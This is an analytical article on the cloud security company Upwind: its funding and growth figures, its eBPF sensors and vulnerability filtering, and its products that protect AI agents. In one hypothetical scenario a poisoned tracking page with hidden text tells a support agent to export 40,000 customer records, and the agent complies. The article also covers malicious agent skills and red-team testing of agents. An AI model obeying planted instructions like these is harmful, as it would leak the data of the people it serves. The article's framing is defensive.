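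Upwind's earlier backers have kept investing. Craft Ventures' *Investing in Upwind Security’s Series B, Triple Down!* attributes the firm's third investment to Upwind's fast product development and attention to customers. These are reasons to like the company more than reasons to pay a particular price. The published arguments from Bessemer, Salesforce Ventures and Craft all date from the Series B, when the valuation was $1.5 billion. Even if they justified that price, they may not justify the current one, which is about 2.5 times as high.

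### Small bases, renewals and costs

Growth percentages are easily large when a company starts with little revenue. Upwind's 900% growth in 2025 added about $18 million of revenue to a base of about $2 million. Its 300% growth in 2026 added about $60 million of ARR. This acceleration in dollars is the best evidence for Upwind in these figures. But even on the slowing growth path described above, Upwind would have to add about $310 million of ARR in the fifth year alone, about five times what it added between January and October 2026.

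The next problem is retention, or whether customers stay and how much they spend. Investors usually measure it as net revenue retention, which is what a company's customers from a year ago pay now divided by what they paid then, counting cancellations as zero. At 120%, the company's revenue would grow by a fifth in a year without any new customers.

Suppose Upwind wants to increase its ARR by 70% next year, from $80 million to $136 million. With net revenue retention of 120%, ARR from existing customers would grow to $96 million, and Upwind would need $40 million from new ones. With retention of 90%, ARR from existing customers would fall to $72 million, and Upwind would need $64 million from new ones, or 60% more. The gap widens every year as the existing business grows.

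Upwind has not published its retention, and even its managers can't know much about it yet. About $60 million of its $80 million in ARR was added after the start of January. If most contracts last a year or more, about three-quarters of that ARR had never come up for renewal when investors bought the Series C. Some customers may also have signed up quickly for protection against new AI threats and could decide a year later that they don't need it.

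It would help to know how much of Upwind's revenue comes from its largest customers. Upwind says "hundreds of organizations" use its product, so the average customer pays between about $80,000 a year, if there are nearly a thousand, and $400,000, if there are only two hundred. If ten customers accounted for half of revenue, losing two or three could wipe out months of growth.

Costs are just as unclear. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the product, such as servers and customer support. At a gross margin of 80%, an ARR of $1.14 billion would leave $912 million a year. At 60% it would leave $684 million, a quarter less, and a careful buyer would pay a lower multiple. Upwind's direct costs may be fairly high, because its sensors collect data continuously and Techzine reports that the software refreshes its map of a customer's cloud every thirty seconds.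 The product's AI agents presumably add to those costs.

Upwind is probably losing money. A startup database listed 413 employees in September. If each costs the company $200,000 a year in pay, taxes and office space, which is a guess, staff alone would cost about $83 million a year, against estimated revenue of $57 million for 2026. Losses are normal at this stage, and a company that has raised $650 million in a year can afford them for a long time. They matter more if Upwind's growth depends on heavy sales spending, because cutting that spending to become profitable would slow growth.

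The growth multiple would look much safer if Upwind published its net revenue retention, gross margin, yearly cash losses and a dated ARR figure. The Series C investors have probably seen all of these. For everyone else, the first good test will come in 2027, when customers who signed up in 2026 decide whether to renew.

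## How the software finds the weaknesses that matter in running systems

Those renewals will depend largely on whether Upwind's product can pick the few dangerous flaws out of a list of thousands. The software collects data from the customer's cloud, links it into a map, ranks the flaws and monitors for attacks. Most descriptions of this process come from Upwind, but outside researchers have tested similar techniques and measured how often they go wrong.

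### Collecting the data

Some of the data comes from the cloud provider. A customer on Amazon Web Services (AWS) creates roles, which are bundles of permissions that let an outside party read parts of the account. According to Upwind's *SaaS Overview*, these roles let Upwind find the customer's accounts, fetch information about their contents and run scans, without deploying anything there. This is how the software would detect that the bicycle shop's storage bucket is public.

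The same access also lets Upwind, which calls itself "runtime-first", sell ordinary snapshot scanning. Upwind copies a disk inside the customer's account, shares the copy with an isolated account that it manages, scans it there and then cleans up. The scans run every 24 hours by default, according to Upwind's *Cloud Scanner*.

The rest of the data comes from sensors. On Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, the customer installs one sensor per machine to cover every container on it. Upwind pairs the sensor with a scanner that lists the libraries and their versions in each container image, the stored package from which containers start. The software needs this list as well as the sensor's record of what runs.

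### How an eBPF program works

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or send data over a network, so a recorder there covers every program on the machine, regardless of programming language.

Developers used to do this with kernel modules, but a bug in a module can crash the whole machine. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of recording system activity and concluded that only eBPF fully met its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety.

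An eBPF recorder for new processes works like this:

1. A developer writes a short program, often in C, and compiles it into bytecode, a set of simple instructions.
2. The sensor asks the kernel to load the bytecode.
3. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks the program before it can run. It rejects the program if a loop might never end, for example, or if an instruction might read memory it shouldn't.
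4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions.
5. The sensor attaches the program to an event, such as the start of a process. The kernel then runs the program every time that event occurs.
6. The program writes the details, such as the process number and the name of the executable, into a ring buffer, an area of memory that the sensor reads continuously.

A recorder for network connections works the same way but attaches to a different event. The verifier protects the machine from a badly written program, but it doesn't check that the program records the right things.

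Upwind's sensor consists of small eBPF programs that run in the Linux kernel and an ordinary process outside the kernel that loads them and reads their output. Upwind says that a failure of that process would not affect the containers or the kernel. AWS's *We invited a direct competitor into Security Hub Extended. Here’s why* describes the sensor as sitting directly in the kernel, while Upwind's documentation describes it as a process outside the kernel, so each describes only part of the sensor.

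The sensor also reads some of the data that programs exchange. According to Upwind's *Leveraging eBPF for Runtime Security* (2025), the sensor attaches to the kernel functions that send and receive messages, reconstructs requests between programs and searches them for sensitive data such as card numbers. It can search encrypted traffic this way only where the unencrypted text is accessible on the machine.

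### From events to a map

A raw event might record only that process 4127 connected to a certain address. The sensor sends these events to Upwind's servers, which add the container's name, the version of its image, the service it belongs to and its permissions in the cloud account. The event then reads something like "version 12 of the photo program contacted the invoice database".

The software stores these facts as a graph, in which each workload, storage bucket or set of permissions is a point and each relationship is a line between two points. Upwind advertises the graph as a live map that shows who owns each running workload, what it connects to and what data it can access.

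In the bicycle shop's graph, one line might run from the internet to the photo program, another from the program to its permissions, and a third from those permissions to the bucket of invoices. A flaw in the photo library is serious because an attacker could follow those lines to customers' data. The same flaw is less serious on an isolated test server because an attacker couldn't use it to reach anything else.

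SC Media's *Upwind Security raises $300 million in Series C funding* also reports that the map refreshes every 30 seconds. If the disk scans run once a day, though, their results can't update that often. A new connection could appear within half a minute, but a flawed library installed on a machine without a sensor might not appear until the next day.

### Ranking the findings

Upwind ranks flaws mainly by whether a program has loaded the flawed package into memory, whether the package is exposed to the internet, whether it can reach sensitive data, and whether an exploit (a working method of attack) exists (Ashur, 2023, *Filter Out the Noise And Focus on the Vulnerabilities that Actually Matter*). It also gives priority to flaws on machines that highly privileged accounts can access.

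Ashur's list also includes whether the vendor has released a fix. This helps customers plan repairs, but a flaw without a fix can be just as dangerous. A customer who filters for flaws with fixes gets a list of the easiest repairs and could miss some of the most urgent problems.

A program may load a package without ever running the package's flawed code. In March 2026 Upwind described a feature that checks whether that code runs. According to *The Revolution in Cloud Security Prioritization* (Michelucci, 2026), a language model reads the public description of a CVE and extracts the names of the flawed functions. The sensor then watches running programs and reports when one of those functions executes.

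The language model is used to identify the affected functions, which most vulnerability databases don't list in a form that software can read, according to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025). The database for the Go programming language does list them. If the model picks the wrong function, the sensor will watch harmless code while the flawed function runs unnoticed. Michelucci gives no error rate for this step.

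Michelucci also calls observed execution "concrete proof of exploitability", which goes too far. The photo program might run a flawed function a thousand times a day on the shop's own pictures without giving strangers any way to supply a picture. It is a worse mistake to assume that a function is safe because it hasn't run so far, since an attacker may deliberately make a program run a function that it never runs in normal use.

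Researchers often call a flaw "reachable" if the program has some route to the flawed function, even if an attacker can't use it. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database program that includes a flawed version of the Brotli compression library. MongoDB has a route to the flawed code but doesn't use it under its default settings.

### An example with 10,000 findings

Suppose the bicycle shop has grown into a large retailer with 500 workloads. A scan produces 10,000 findings, each one CVE on one workload. The numbers in this example are invented.

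| Filter, applied in order | Findings removed | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,000 |
| A program loaded the package in the past seven days | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| The workload accepts connections from the internet | 2,000 | 500 |
| The workload can reach customer data or powerful permissions | 350 | 150 |
| A working exploit exists | 110 | 40 |

If each finding takes ten minutes to check, the full list would take one person about 1,667 hours, or most of a working year, and the short list would take less than seven hours. Fewer than 40 repairs may be needed, because one new container image can fix the same library in every container that starts from it.

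### What a wrong filter costs

A short list is useful only if it contains the right findings. Suppose an expert with unlimited time checked all 10,000 findings and found 50 that were dangerous, and the short list includes 32 of them.

- **Precision** is the share of the listed findings that are dangerous. Here it is 32 out of 40, or 80%.
- **Recall** is the share of the dangerous findings that are on the list. Here it is 32 out of 50, or 64%.

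The unfiltered list had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 0.5%. The filters made it usable but dropped 18 dangerous findings.

Six of those 18 could have the same cause. On the last night of each month, six servers run an invoicing program that accepts order files from trade customers over the internet and reads them with a flawed library. If the retailer applies its filters on the 20th, they remove all six findings because no program has loaded the library in the past seven days. The flaw is still there when the program runs on the 31st and an attacker sends it a malicious file.

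The retailer could use 35 days of records instead. If this returned the six dangerous findings to the list along with six harmless ones, the list would have 52 findings, 38 of them dangerous. Recall would rise to 76% and precision would fall to 73%. That seems well worth two extra hours of checking, but the records would still miss a program that runs once a year for the tax return. Michelucci doesn't say how long a function has to be idle before Upwind's software treats it as unused.

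Low recall is also hard for a customer to notice. Staff see false alarms every day, but they may learn about a missed flaw only after a break-in. This gives every vendor a reason to put more effort into shortening the list than into checking what the filters removed.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked what a filter removed. Their filter used Joern, a tool that analyzes code without running it, to work out which functions in two Python programs could run. When they ran asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 functions that Joern had ruled out ran. In Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 did. These error rates are unusually high because the researchers studied programs where Joern disagreed with a map of function calls that other researchers had drawn by hand.

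The result supports Upwind's argument for watching software run instead of relying on analysis of its code. But it also shows the month-end problem. Asciinema's test script ran only 86 of the 113 functions, and the other 27 ran only when the researchers added more tests. A sensor that recorded just the test script would have marked those 27 as unused. Joern had also ruled out the code behind five security warnings, but all five pieces of code ran, three of them only in the added tests.

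One remedy is for the software to return "unknown" as well as yes or no, and to keep the unknown findings on the list. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule like this, and it restored 62 of asciinema's 113 wrongly excluded functions but none of the five security warnings.

### Detecting an attack in progress

The software also has to catch attackers who get in through a flaw that nobody has fixed or even found. It does this partly by comparing each workload's behaviour with a baseline, a model of what that workload normally does. Upwind's *Security Baselines* says the software builds the baseline from 24 hours of processes, connections and file activity, and combines it with an existing model of common technologies. Upwind's examples of what triggers an alert include a command line opening in a container that shouldn't have one and a sudden rise in data going to unknown addresses.

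If the 24 hours fall in the middle of the month, the invoicing program's first run will look abnormal and may set off a false alarm. An attack already under way during those 24 hours could also end up in the baseline as normal behaviour.

Known attack patterns help with both problems, because the software can recognise them without a baseline. Upwind's *Cloud Detection & Response (CDR)* also lists the cloud provider's activity logs as a source. These logs cover attacks in which a thief uses a stolen key from a laptop and never touches a machine with a sensor.

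If each of the retailer's 500 workloads did one unusual but harmless thing a week, the security team would get about 70 false alarms a day. Upwind (2025) therefore links related events into one incident, which it calls a "threat story". Suppose the photo program opens a command line, downloads a file and reads an access key, and someone then uses that key to list the company's storage buckets. The team would get one incident instead of four alerts. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud security startup Upwind raises $250M funding round* (2026) reports that the software also produces a timeline of how a breach started and how far it spread. Upwind's AI agents can do some of the investigation.

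The software then traces the problem to its origin. The sensor's records identify the container image, which leads to the build that produced it and then to the code. This works even after the container is gone. Tracing the origin matters because restarting a flawed container doesn't help if the new one starts from the same image. Upwind also connects to customers' software release systems, so developers can catch some flaws before release.

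The sensor can also stop a container or block a process. This could end an attack within seconds, but it makes false alarms more harmful. An unnecessary alert about the invoicing program would waste a few minutes, while blocking the program could stop a month's invoices from going out.

### Snapshot scanning compared with sensors

Snapshot scanning is quick to set up and doesn't slow the machines down, advantages that Microsoft's *Agentless machine scanning* also lists. The main drawback is the gap between scans, which is 12 hours in Datadog's *Agentless Scanning* and 24 hours by default at Upwind.

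Snapshot scans also cover systems that are difficult or impossible to fit with a sensor. Upwind uses its own scanners for machines with older operating systems and for serverless functions, which are small programs that run on machines the cloud provider manages. When a group of machines grows and shrinks with demand, Upwind scans only one as a sample, so it could miss a change on any of the others.

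| Question | Snapshot scanning | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Which flawed packages are on the disk? | Yes | Only with a separate scan |
| Do the settings expose the workload or its data? | Yes | Only in part, from the traffic it records |
| Has a program loaded the package? | No | Yes, while the sensor is recording |
| Is someone attacking the machine now? | No | Often |
| Does it work without installing software on each machine? | Yes | No |

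Advocates of runtime security reply that a complete list is not much use if nobody has time to read it. Michelucci argues that security teams can only infer from a static scan which flaws matter, while a sensor can show them which code runs. AWS makes a similar case for Upwind, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the product through its own security service.

Upwind also argues that snapshot scanning has hidden costs. Ashur (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Agentless Cloud Scanning*, estimates that scanning 100 machines a day costs $500–800 a month in the vendor's cloud and $150–250 in the customer's. These figures compare two kinds of snapshot scanning, so they don't show whether sensors are cheaper. Upwind sells both kinds, including the vendor-hosted one that Ashur criticises.

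Snapshot scanning can provide most of the information needed to rank findings without a sensor, which is the best argument for it. Cloud settings show which workloads are open to the internet and what their permissions allow, and public databases list known exploits. In the retailer's example, only the first filter needs a sensor. Without it, the other three filters would leave 160 findings instead of 40, assuming a quarter of the packages are loaded at every stage, as at the first.

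Checking a list of 160 would take about 27 hours, which a small security team could manage, so a sensor may be more of a convenience than a necessity for ranking flaws. The case for sensors is stronger for catching attacks. Houssel and colleagues point out that a snapshot shows how files have changed, but not which processes ran or what they connected to.

### What sensors miss and what they cost

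The sensor records activity only on machines where it is installed, and some machines can't run it. It requires Kubernetes 1.20 or later (Upwind, *Kubernetes*) or, on Windows, Windows Server 2016 or later (Upwind, *Windows Hosts*). The Windows sensor uses Microsoft's built-in event tracing instead of eBPF, and its listed sources cover processes, network connections and internet name lookups, but not file activity. According to AWS's post, Upwind is still building wider Windows coverage.

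Missing sensors are especially risky when the software uses sensor data to filter findings. If 50 of the retailer's 500 workloads had no sensor and the software treated their packages as never loaded, every flaw on those 50 would disappear from the list. The safe choice is to mark those packages "unknown".

Sensors also use processing power, and the amount depends on what they record. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, the extra processor time needed to record a single type of event with eBPF was about 1% to 2% with many network connections or new processes, and 7% to 13% when 50,000 files were created. The figure for files may be higher partly because the sensor has to work out where each file is. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) tested a tool that checks files as programs open them, and found that working out the file's path took about 70% of the time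 for each check.

Recording everything takes much more processor time. In *Waiting at the front door* (2026), a tool that recorded selected network events used about 0.75% of the processor's time, while another that monitored every relevant kernel function used upwards of 25%. Upwind filters events inside the kernel, which should keep its processor use towards the lower end of that range. But none of these studies tested Upwind's sensor, and Upwind promises "minimal system impact" in its white paper without giving a figure for processor use.

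Sensors can also lose events under heavy load. Houssel and colleagues tested four research systems that build graphs from kernel events, and all four lost 90% to 100% of the events in most tests. A fifth system, which doesn't build a graph, lost none. These were demanding tests, and commercial products may do much better, but the results are another reason not to treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

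### The claim of 98% fewer alerts

Upwind's best-known performance figures come from its Series B announcement in January 2026. The longer version in Help Net Security says customers "report a 98% reduction in security alerts and 60% fewer irrelevant CVEs". It doesn't say how many customers reported this, what they used before, how long they measured or who decided which CVEs were irrelevant. Without a published method, nobody outside the company can check the figures.

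The company and its investors have made similar claims before. In 2023 Greylock wrote that Upwind cut unnecessary alerts "by a factor of 10", or 90%. An Upwind blog post claimed a "95% reduction in noise". Shachar told Greylock that the software could find the five real threats among 33,000 misconfigurations, which would be a reduction of more than 99.9%. The figures may differ because the product improved or they measure different things.

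The two figures from January must count different things. A 98% cut would reduce the retailer's 10,000 findings to 200. Removing 60% of the 9,950 harmless findings would leave about 4,030 in total, assuming the filter kept all 50 dangerous ones. The alerts in the 98% figure probably include warnings about suspicious behaviour, and grouping those can shrink the count a lot. For example, combining 50 related alerts into one incident reduces the count by 98% without discarding any of them.

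Independent studies have measured similar reductions, though only for flawed packages.

| Who measured it | What they counted | Before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind's customers, according to the company | Security alerts | Not published | 98% |
| Upwind's customers, according to the company | Irrelevant CVEs | Not published | 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Findings in 16 open-source projects | 113 to 42 | 63% |
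| Zhou and colleagues | Findings in 12 Go projects | 121 to 31 | 74% |
| The developers of VulTracer, cited in *SCARVA* | False alarms from a JavaScript package checker | Not given | 94% |

The first study by Zhou and colleagues is the most useful comparison, because they checked all 113 findings by hand and found that only nine were real. Removing findings where the project never used the flawed function left 42, including all nine real ones, so the share that were real rose from 8% to 21%. The researchers say this removed 61.9% of the false alarms, although their counts give 68%. Either way, Upwind's 60% is quite believable, and so is a higher number.

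The 98% figure is harder to judge, since none of these studies counted alerts about suspicious behaviour. Customers' comments are mixed. One anonymous reviewer on AWS praises Upwind's "low noise", while another complains that the number of vulnerability findings can "quickly become overwhelming".

A percentage reduction in alerts doesn't measure recall, the share of alerts for real attacks that the filter keeps. A filter that deleted 98% of alerts at random would match Upwind's figure but would also delete about 98% of the alerts for real attacks.

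A customer could test recall by checking some of the findings that the filters removed, but a small random sample could miss many dangerous ones. If the retailer checked 200 of its 9,960 removed findings and found nothing dangerous, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 150 of them (1.5%) were dangerous. The retailer would do better to start with findings that failed only one filter, such as the one for the library that loads at the end of the month.

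## How it protects AI agents, and uses AI agents for defence

Upwind sells two products that involve AI agents. AI Security protects the AI that customers run, such as a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. The Agentic Pack is a group of Upwind's own AI agents, called Blue, Red and Green, that do some of the work of a customer's security staff. If the bicycle retailer's support chatbot began to leak customer records, AI Security should send an alert, and Blue might then investigate. Both products use the sensor data and the map of the customer's cloud.

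### Finding the AI that a company already uses

Upwind starts with an inventory of a customer's AI tools, because employees often set them up without telling the security team. For each AI agent, Upwind lists its model, whether its guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs) are on, when it last ran and which account it acts under, according to The Next Web's *Upwind, the next-gen wiz, now secures every corner of the AI stack*. The inventory also covers connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data, and flags those open to the internet.

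Agents built with a cloud provider's AI service are easy to find because the provider keeps a list of them, but AI on a company's own servers leaves only indirect traces. AWS, for example, looks for it in lists of installed software and in records of the domain names that machines look up.

Upwind's *AI-BOM, AI-Inventory, AI-NHI* divides the results into a catalogue of AI systems, a list of each system's parts, and a map of the identities the systems use. The identity map probably matters most for the retailer, because if the support agent's account can read every customer's record, so can anyone who takes control of the agent.

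Some AI use never touches a company's cloud, for example if an employee pastes customers' addresses into an outside chatbot from a laptop. In August 2026 Upwind extended its map to outside AI providers, importing their settings, workspaces and user lists. *Introducing the Upwind AI Graph* (Limor, 2026) adds that the software alerts the security team when someone sends one of these providers sensitive data in a prompt or an attached file.

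### A support agent reads a poisoned web page

An AI agent works in a loop. A program sends the model text containing the developers' instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses the next step. If a tool fetches a stranger's web page, the page therefore reaches the model in the same form as the developers' instructions.

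Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the model will read and hoping it will follow them instead of its user or developers. Upwind writes that an agent "can't tell the difference" between its developers' instructions and planted ones. That slightly overstates the problem, since AI companies train models to give developers priority, but the training doesn't always work.

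Suppose a shopper asks the retailer's AI support agent why a parcel is late and pastes a link to what looks like the courier's tracking page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to verify the delivery by exporting all customer records to a certain address, and the agent follows it.

| What the agent does | What Upwind could record | A possible innocent explanation |
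|---|---|---|
| Opens the tracking page | The address and, in some setups, the page's text | Shoppers often send such links |
| Requests 40,000 customer records | The query, the account and the size of the reply | The agent also prepares a monthly customer report |
| Sends data to an unknown address | The destination and the amount of data | The retailer has just hired a new courier |

The support agent uses its own valid account throughout, so the database's access rules allow the export. Those rules check whether the agent may read customer records, but not whether it needs 40,000 of them to answer a question about one parcel. Upwind makes the same point about AI systems in general, saying that the account, the tool and the network request can each be normal but still be risky in combination.

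What the software records depends on where the agent runs and how it is monitored. A sensor on the retailer's own server could capture the agent's connections and any readable requests. If the agent runs inside a cloud provider's AI service, the retailer has no machine to install a sensor on and must rely on the provider's logs. tl;dr sec explains that Prempti, a tool that checks a coding agent's actions before they run, covers what the agent declares but not what the programs it starts then do. A sensor in the operating system is better at recording what those programs do than what the agent declares.

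Upwind's AI Detection & Response, or AI DR, builds a baseline for each AI agent, as Upwind's software already does for workloads. According to SiliconANGLE's *Upwind adds context scanning for AI agents* (2026), the baseline covers the tools and data an agent normally uses and what an ordinary session looks like. AI DR then combines any departure from the baseline with context such as the agent's permissions and the sensitivity of the data.

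As with threat stories, combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose the support agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, and the software raises an alarm only when the agent reads an outside page, requests many customers' records and contacts a new address, all in one conversation. If that happens innocently once in 100,000 conversations, the retailer gets about seven false alarms a year. But an attacker could avoid triggering the alarm by having the agent reveal one other customer's record in its reply, which requires no large export or new address.

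A second AI model could check whether the agent's actions fit the shopper's question. This would probably catch the export. However, the second model may have to read the poisoned page to do this, and the page could contain instructions for it as well.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. If each record is two kilobytes, the export is 80 megabytes and takes about six seconds on a fairly ordinary connection. SiliconANGLE says AI DR suggests responses, such as cancelling the agent's session or reducing its permissions. A person who reads the suggestion ten minutes later can limit further damage but can't retrieve the data.

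The retailer would do better to give the support agent access only to the orders of the shopper it is talking to. The same attack would then expose one customer's records instead of 40,000, even if nobody noticed it. Upwind's inventory can help by showing which agents have more access than they need.

### Checking instructions before an agent follows them

Agents also load instructions from components that other people wrote, such as skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular task. Upwind gives the example of an engineer who installs a popular skill for analyzing logs. One setup step is to download a script from an unfamiliar website and run it. The step looks like routine maintenance, but it lets a stranger choose what runs on a laptop with access to the company's code and cloud.

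Upwind's AI Agent Context Scanner collects instructions from laptops, cloud workloads and outside AI services. It searches them for malicious patterns, runs the software they depend on in an isolated environment, and tries to work out what they would make an agent do. An ordinary vulnerability scanner would probably pass the log skill, because the skill has no flawed code and no applicable CVE.

The scanner suits components that stay the same for a while. The skill's author could serve a harmless script on the day of the scan and a harmful one a week later, so the safest approach is to flag the skill for downloading and running any outside code. The poisoned tracking page is even harder to catch, because the agent opens it seconds after the shopper sends the link. Upwind lists outside content that arrives through MCP connections as something that loads instructions, but does not explain whether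 the scanner can hold back a page until the check is complete.

### What was available in October 2026 and what was planned

*The next wave is here*, Upwind's post about the Series C, presents several of these tools as work in progress. Pogorelec quotes Shachar as saying in the post that the company is building sensors for endpoints (laptops and other staff devices) and scanners for agents and skills, and is "reinventing our inventory graph". First versions of all three already existed.

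| Product | Status before the Series C | Announced as planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory and map | Part of an AI suite from December 2025; extended to outside AI providers in August 2026 | A new inventory graph |
| AI DR | On general release since 30 July 2026 | – |
| Scanner for agents and skills | Announced on 30 July 2026 | Further development |
| Endpoint sensor | First version announced on 25 June 2026 | Blocking, browser interception and a behaviour baseline for each agent |
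| Blue | In beta since 20 August 2026 | – |
| Red and Green | Launched on 13 May 2026 | – |

The endpoint sensor has the largest mismatch between the features Upwind advertises and those it lists as still to come. It runs on macOS and Windows and records prompts, the AI provider, the user's identity and the sensitivity of the data. Shachar (2026), in *Announcing Upwind AI Sensor for Endpoints*, says customers can use it to "alert, investigate, or block threats", but lists blocking an interaction before it completes as future work. The same post says the sensor monitors AI use in the browser, but lists browser-level visibility as a coming feature. A customer buying the sensor in June should probably have assumed that it could record AI interactions but not yet block them.

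Its main attraction is that it links activity on laptops to activity in the cloud. The Next Web (2026) reports that it matches MCP connections from developers' machines with cloud identities and actions, so an investigator could follow the log skill from a laptop to a server it changed. Upwind's claim that older endpoint tools can't tell people from AI agents is too sweeping. Elastic traced one attempt to extract stored passwords to a session of Cursor, a coding agent, and endpoint controls blocked the attempt.

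### Aegis and the research lab

Upwind gained some of its expertise in this area by buying Aegis, an Israeli startup that had worked in secret on detecting attacks that involve AI agents. It announced the purchase on 23 September 2026. Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026) reports that Aegis was nine months old, had raised several million dollars and reportedly had no customers or revenue. Upwind did not disclose the price. Globes cites market sources who estimate it at about $30 million in shares, and Calcalist puts it at "tens of millions".

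Paying in shares saved cash but gave up part of Upwind. Shares worth $30 million would be 0.8% of the company at the $3.8 billion valuation, or 2% at January's $1.5 billion. No source reports which valuation the two sides used.

The company Upwind bought had no sales, so Upwind was paying for the technology and the founders, Omri Limor and Saar Ankonina, who had worked on cyberattacks in the Israeli army's Unit 8200. The two companies had worked together for several months, so Upwind knew what it was buying. Limor was writing product announcements for Upwind by 5 August, seven weeks before Upwind announced the deal.

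Limor and Ankonina now lead Upwind's AI research lab. In September it had 12 developers and researchers from both companies and was due to grow to 25 within three months. That is a small team in a company of about 400 people, but a reasonable size for finding new attack techniques and turning them into detection rules. Pogorelec lists the lab's subjects as AI security, agentic security, advanced AI systems, and frontier models and benchmarks.

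### Blue, Red and Green

Upwind released its second product in May. Shachar (2026), in *The next wave of AI is here. Upwind becomes Agentic*, writes that the company spent 18 months on it and chose three slow tasks that customers face after an alert: investigating it, checking whether the danger is real, and fixing the cause. An agent handles each task, and a fourth, Choppy, answers questions and passes work to the other three.

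| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Investigate a possible attack | Test whether a weakness is exploitable | Propose fixes |
| Inputs | Recent events, threat intelligence, the cloud map | Settings, exposed services, identities, the cloud map | Findings of all kinds, code, ownership |
| Output | A verdict with evidence | Attack paths and their likely damage | A repair plan or proposed code change |
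| Documented human approval | None before an investigation; staff review the verdict | None described before a test | Required before any change |

SecurityBrief reports that customers control how staff review and carry out the agents' recommendations. Green has the most clearly documented approval step.

### How Blue investigates an attack

Blue starts work when a new threat story appears, such as the earlier one in which the photo program downloads a file and reads an access key. Michelucci (2026), in *Introducing the Upwind Blue Agent*, describes these steps:

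1. Blue waits briefly so that related events can arrive, then collects them and forms a first hypothesis, perhaps that someone has exploited the photo library.
2. It checks the download address and the file's digital fingerprint against lists of known threats.
3. A component called the Case Manager decides which questions are still open, such as whether anyone has used the stolen key.
4. Specialist investigators for cloud, process and network data work on those questions at the same time.
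5. Blue returns a verdict of true positive, false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence level.

The report separates evidence that raises suspicion from evidence that lowers it, and reconstructs the order of events. Staff can ask follow-up questions. If the threat story changes later, Upwind marks the investigation as outdated.

Blue can look back over only seven days of runtime records. If it checked whether the latest run of the retailer's month-end invoicing program was normal, those records would not include the previous run. They would also lack the first traces of an attacker who broke in ten days ago and then waited.

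Upwind promises on its product page, *Agentic Security*, that Blue will investigate every alert and deliver a "definitive verdict", but Michelucci limits it to "eligible" threat stories and allows for inconclusive results. Michelucci's version is the better design, because an agent that must always choose yes or no will sometimes guess.

Upwind tests Blue on cases with known answers and uses another language model to score the accuracy of Blue's verdicts and reasoning. Michelucci doesn't publish the scores. The scoring model may miss some of the same things Blue does, so the most useful results are Blue's verdicts on attacks that people have confirmed.

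### What Red can prove

Red looks for routes an attacker could take, including ones that link several minor weaknesses. *Building Autonomous Cloud & AI Security*, which Harel, Saban and colleagues wrote with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how NVIDIA's language model Nemotron 3 Super selects which weaknesses deserve a closer look.

It isn't entirely clear how often Red attacks something and how often it only reasons about an attack. Upwind says on its product page that Red "probes" the live environment, but its *Validate Real Cloud Risk with Red, the Validation Agent* mostly describes Red as analyzing how an attacker could move through the system. A successful attack proves that a weakness is exploitable, whereas a route that looks plausible on a map may still be blocked by a firewall. Wiz, whose competing product is also called the Red Agent, says it gives customers proof that an attack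 ran and steps to reproduce it, which staff can check.

Red also connects the two products. When it discovers a customer's AI agent, it automatically runs garak, NVIDIA's free tool for attacking AI systems, and tests for prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and excessive permissions. This could expose the retailer's problem before a criminal finds it.

A passed test is limited evidence, though, because an attack can fail against a model many times and then succeed. Suppose a poisoned page works once in every 50 attempts. A test of 20 attempts would miss the problem about two times in three, while an attacker who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

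Testing can also do harm. If garak got the live support agent to export records or issue refunds, those exports and refunds might be real. Upwind says Red tests "safely", but Harel and colleagues don't describe how, or mention any approval before a test starts. The retailer could test a copy of the agent with fake customers and refunds, but the copy would need the same permissions as the original for the result to mean much.

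Upwind also suggests that Red can show customers which risks they can "stop worrying about". Like the earlier filters, this could lead customers to dismiss real dangers. Those filters left the retailer with 40 findings, including 32 of the 50 dangerous ones. If Red confirmed 24 of the 32 and staff ignored the rest, recall would fall from 64% to 48%. Fixing the 24 first and keeping the other 16 findings on the list would be safer.

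### One fix for many findings

Green traces findings to their common cause. Suppose 120 of the retailer's workloads start from the same outdated base image, and that image contains 30 flawed packages. Those packages account for 3,600 of the 10,000 findings, and updating the image could remove all 3,600.

According to Upwind, Green analyzes a finding, traces it to the relevant code or setting, and writes a plan that explains what should change and why. It can then prepare the change, often as a pull request (a proposed edit that engineers review before adding it to the code). Upwind says Green asks for human approval before it changes or runs anything.

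The number of findings removed is not a very good measure of success. If the 3,600 findings include only two of the retailer's 50 dangerous ones, a small permission change that blocks the route to six dangerous findings should come first. Upwind says Green ranks changes by the risk they remove, which is the right goal, but the ranking depends on how accurately that risk is estimated.

A fix applied to 120 workloads can break all of them. For example, a new version of the photo library might remove a function that the website needs. The retailer could first try the new image on five less important workloads and wait a day. Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent* describes another precaution, in which the agent marks steps as suggestions if they could interrupt a service.

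Upwind's recent publicity makes Green sound more independent than its documentation does. Upwind announced in October that its agents "remediate risks in your infrastructure at machine speed", and Riley reports the company's claim that they can carry out fixes. If engineers have to approve each fix, only the preparation happens at machine speed. If Green prepared 200 changes in a day and each took 15 minutes to review carefully, engineers would need 50 hours to check them. They would either fall behind or start approving changes without reading them, so a few well-chosen fixes are more useful than many correct ones.

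### Time saved and attacks missed

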